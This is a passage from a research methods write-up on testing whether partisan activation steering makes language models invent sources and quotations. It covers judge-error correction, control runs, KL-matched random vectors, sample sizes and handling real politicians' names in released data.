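The correction can make a large difference. RefChecker's results in Badalova and Mayr's test amount to a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 49%. If the true shares of fabricated references were 20% without steering and 25% with it, a judge with those error rates would flag about 60% and 62%, shrinking the difference from 5 points to about 2. The correction recovers the true shares, but it divides by 0.46, which more than doubles any random error in the flagged share.

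The human labels limit how precise the correction can be. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity needed about 200 human-labelled answers for a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points, even with unlimited judge-labelled answers. To reduce the labelling, they start with a pilot sample of about ten answers of each type, then label more of whichever type contributes more uncertainty.

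The human-labelled sample should include text from every run. Steering may turn essays into news copy, and a judge may be less accurate on news than on essays. Using the same pair of error rates for both could then create a false difference between runs or hide a real one.

Some model judges fail even when the task is easy for people. In SteerCheck, three people rated 1,368 answers and agreed almost perfectly. The judge, Gemma 3 27B, had a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.56 against their labels, where 1 is perfect. This was well below the 0.80 that SteerCheck had required in advance. SteerCheck therefore used the human ratings for its main conclusions and treated the judge's other labels as descriptive.

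### Citing more or citing less accurately

A total count of fabrications mixes two quantities that the explanations treat differently:

fabrications per response = attributions per response × share fabricated

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Run | Responses | Attributions | Fabricated | Attributions per response | Share fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 300 | 60 | 12 | 0.20 | 20% |
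| Steered | 300 | 180 | 45 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Prompted stance | 300 | 170 | 42 | 0.57 | 25% |

Steering raises the number of fabrications from 12 to 45, a factor of 3.75. The steered model names three times as many sources, and the share that is fabricated is 1.25 times as high (3 × 1.25 = 3.75). Most of the increase therefore comes from naming more sources.

In the prompted-stance control, an unsteered model that argues the same position produces 42 fabrications, nearly as many as the steered model, with almost the same split. Both changes can therefore occur without steering, which would point to the stance as the cause. If the control had instead produced 65 attributions and 13 fabrications, the stance alone would explain almost none of the increase.

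The split also reveals misleading improvements. A new steering method might halve the number of fabrications only because the model names half as many sources, with the same share of them fabricated.

### Which runs to compare

Each run below uses the same prompts, and each can rule out a different account of the result.

| Run | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | The model would have invented as many sources anyway |
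| Prompted stance, without steering | The inventions require steering |
| Random direction | Any push of this size has the same effect |
| Reversed sign | The effect belongs to one political side |
| Party direction ablated | The model needs its ordinary party signal in order to invent sources |
| Several strengths | The result depends on one unusual setting |
| Partisan score kept within its natural range | Inventions appear only at abnormal values |
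| Steered activations moved back towards the normal region | Leaving that region causes the inventions |

The prompted-stance run requires the most care. Its text should match the steered text in genre and in partisanship, as rated by a judge that doesn't know which text is which. If the steered model writes news copy, the prompt should ask for a news story. Another option is to give the unsteered model a partisan opening, such as "a nightmare for taxpayers, says Rep.", and let it continue.

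The experimenter can keep the partisan score within its natural range by measuring it on ordinary text and setting it to values found there, much as Che and Li did when they swapped familiarity values between questions. For the run that moves activations back, the experimenter could use the diffusion-model repair and apply it to an unsteered run as well.

The next table gives each explanation's simplest predictions about invented sources. It adds a run that removes a suspected component, such as a tendency to cite, from the steering vector.

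| Run | Disruption | Entanglement | Learned association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Fewer than with steering | Fewer than with steering | Fewer than with steering |
| Prompted stance | Fewer than with steering | Fewer than with steering | About as many as with steering |
| Random direction | Larger share fabricated than without steering | Little change from unsteered | Little change from unsteered |
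| Reversed sign | More in both directions | More in one direction, fewer in the other | More in both directions |
| Party direction ablated | Little change from unsteered | Little change from unsteered | Little change from unsteered |
| Suspected component removed from the vector | About as many as before | Fewer, with the same stance | About as many as before |
| Several strengths | Keep rising with strength | Keep rising with strength | Rise with the stance, then level off |
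| Score within natural range | Little change from unsteered | Small increase | Increase in line with the stance |
| Activations moved back | Smaller share fabricated | Little change | Little change |

All three explanations agree on what the unsteered run should show and on what ablation should show. The unsteered run is still essential as a baseline, and ablation is worth including because it produced the Jonathan Turley byline.

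Disruption and entanglement make the same predictions for the prompted-stance run and for increasing steering strength. Entanglement and learned association make the same predictions for random vectors and for moving activations back, and they are hard to tell apart within the natural range. Disruption and learned association both predict more inventions when the sign is reversed, but under learned association the invented names should be allies of whichever side the text argues for, while under disruption they should favour neither side. A symmetrical result across the two signs is evidence against only the simplest form of entanglement.

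Together, the prompted-stance and random-direction runs mostly distinguish between disruption, learned association and entanglement. If random vectors make citations less accurate, disruption is contributing. If they don't, and the prompted model invents as many sources as the steered one, learned association is the best explanation. If neither control produces the inventions, entanglement is the most likely explanation, and removing the suspected component can test it directly.

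If the stance and disruption both contribute, their effects should show up in how often the model cites sources and what share of those citations are false. Suppose the steered and prompted models cite equally often, but a larger share of the steered model's citations are false, and a random vector also raises that share without making the model cite more. The stance would then explain why the model cites sources, and disruption would explain why more of its citations are false.

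### Is a random vector a fair comparison?

SteerCheck shows how much the random-direction control depends on its design. Luo, Liang and Xuan tested whether a steering vector's effect comes from the concept it is labeled with. Their main test used a difference-of-means vector intended to make Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with a user's mistakes.

Researchers usually give the random vector the same length as the real one. But the model may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others, so vectors of equal length can disturb it by very different amounts. SteerCheck instead adjusts each vector's length until it changes the model's next-token predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. For small pushes, it is roughly

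KL ≈ ½ c² · vᵀFv

where c is the length of the push, v is its direction and F describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Matching c alone leaves vᵀFv free to vary.

With this matching, 320 random vectors had on average 26.5% of the real vector's effect, and none had a larger effect than the real vector. In Ong and colleagues' small control, random vectors produced only about a thirtieth of a typical side effect. The two studies measured different things, so matching may not explain the whole gap, but it could easily explain some of it. A test of false attribution should match vectors by length in one run and by KL divergence in another, because either is a reasonable definition of equal steering strength.

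A steering vector can have a larger effect than random vectors and still be mislabelled. Random vectors are almost perpendicular to the real one, but Luo, Liang and Xuan found that vectors with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the real one produced 73% of its effect. They calculated this after the main experiment, for one behaviour at one layer of one model. If partisan steering behaves similarly, a vector for a combative tone or for news style might overlap slightly with the party direction and produce most of the same inventions, so the experimenter should also steer with rival vectors like these.

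A stricter control rebuilt the vector from the same pairs of examples after randomly swapping the labels within pairs. Four of the 320 rebuilt vectors outperformed the original, enough for the original to fail the test. But a quarter of the rebuilt vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original, and those four were all above 0.8, so the control kept much of the direction it was meant to scramble. Anyone who swaps party labels this way should report those cosines.

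Another of their tests could be adapted to check for invented sources. It used two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. Steering improved the models' scores when the user was wrong in all four comparisons, but lowered them when the user was right in three. The models may have become more inclined to disagree. Similarly, a vector that seems to stop a model inventing quotations might only make it deny all quotations, including real ones. A fair test would ask the steered model about both real and invented quotations.

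Before concluding that a partisan vector has no effect, the experimenter needs to know the test could have detected one. SteerCheck used steering from English into French as a positive control, and the effect passed SteerCheck's tests in both models. A vector for citing sources could serve the same purpose here. Ong and colleagues found that steering reliably changes how explicitly Gemma-3-4B cites sources, so if this vector doesn't raise the attribution count on that model, the extractor or the prompts are probably at fault.

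### How many responses are enough?

In the invented example, three hundred responses per run would be enough to show that citing increased, but not that accuracy fell. If every attribution were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.2 to 4.0 for the threefold rise in citing, and from about 0.7 to 2.2 for the 1.25-fold rise in the fabricated share. The second interval includes no change and even a decrease.

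To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% at the 5% significance level, an evaluation would need about 700 unsteered attributions and 2,100 steered ones. At the citing rates in the example, collecting that many would take 3,500 responses per run.

Attributions from the same prompt aren't independent, so the real number is higher. A headline about the Supreme Court may produce a byline almost every time, while a question about cars produces none. If each prompt yields m attributions whose results have a correlation of ρ, clustering multiplies the required sample by

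1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten attributions per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 2,800 attributions contain about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. With two per prompt, the factor falls to 1.2, and 2,800 attributions contain about as much information as 2,300 independent ones. Money is therefore better spent on new prompts than on more samples from old ones.

Using the same prompts in every run also lets the experimenter compare results within each prompt. To get reliable confidence intervals, the experimenter can repeatedly resample whole prompts, with all their answers, instead of individual attributions. Ye and colleagues similarly allowed for variation between target behaviours as well as between questions.

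Nine runs and five kinds of attribution also give 45 possible comparisons, and about two of them would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The experimenter should name the main comparison before generating any text, much as Luo, Liang and Xuan fixed their thresholds in advance.

### Real people in the data

A simple count gives equal weight to the wrong subtitle on *iGen* and an invented confession by a living politician. Evaluators should report invented statements by real people separately and note how damaging they are. An invented statement that matches the person's known views does less harm than one that reverses them, and a false admission of wrongdoing does the most. A statement that matches the person's views may be harder to catch, because a reader who knows their politics has no reason to doubt it.

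The evaluation can itself cause harm, since it may produce hundreds of false quotations attributed to named people. If researchers post them online as plain text, search engines may index them and developers may train new models on them. A later checker could then find a quotation on the web and mark it as supported.

Switching to fictional politicians would avoid this, but it would also remove what is being measured, since a fictional senator has no real statements for a model to misquote. It's better to keep the real names during the test and replace them with descriptions such as "Republican congressman A" in any public dataset, with the originals available to reviewers on request. If a paper needs to print a real name, it should state next to the quotation whether the checkers found the quotation to be fabricated or merely couldn't trace it.
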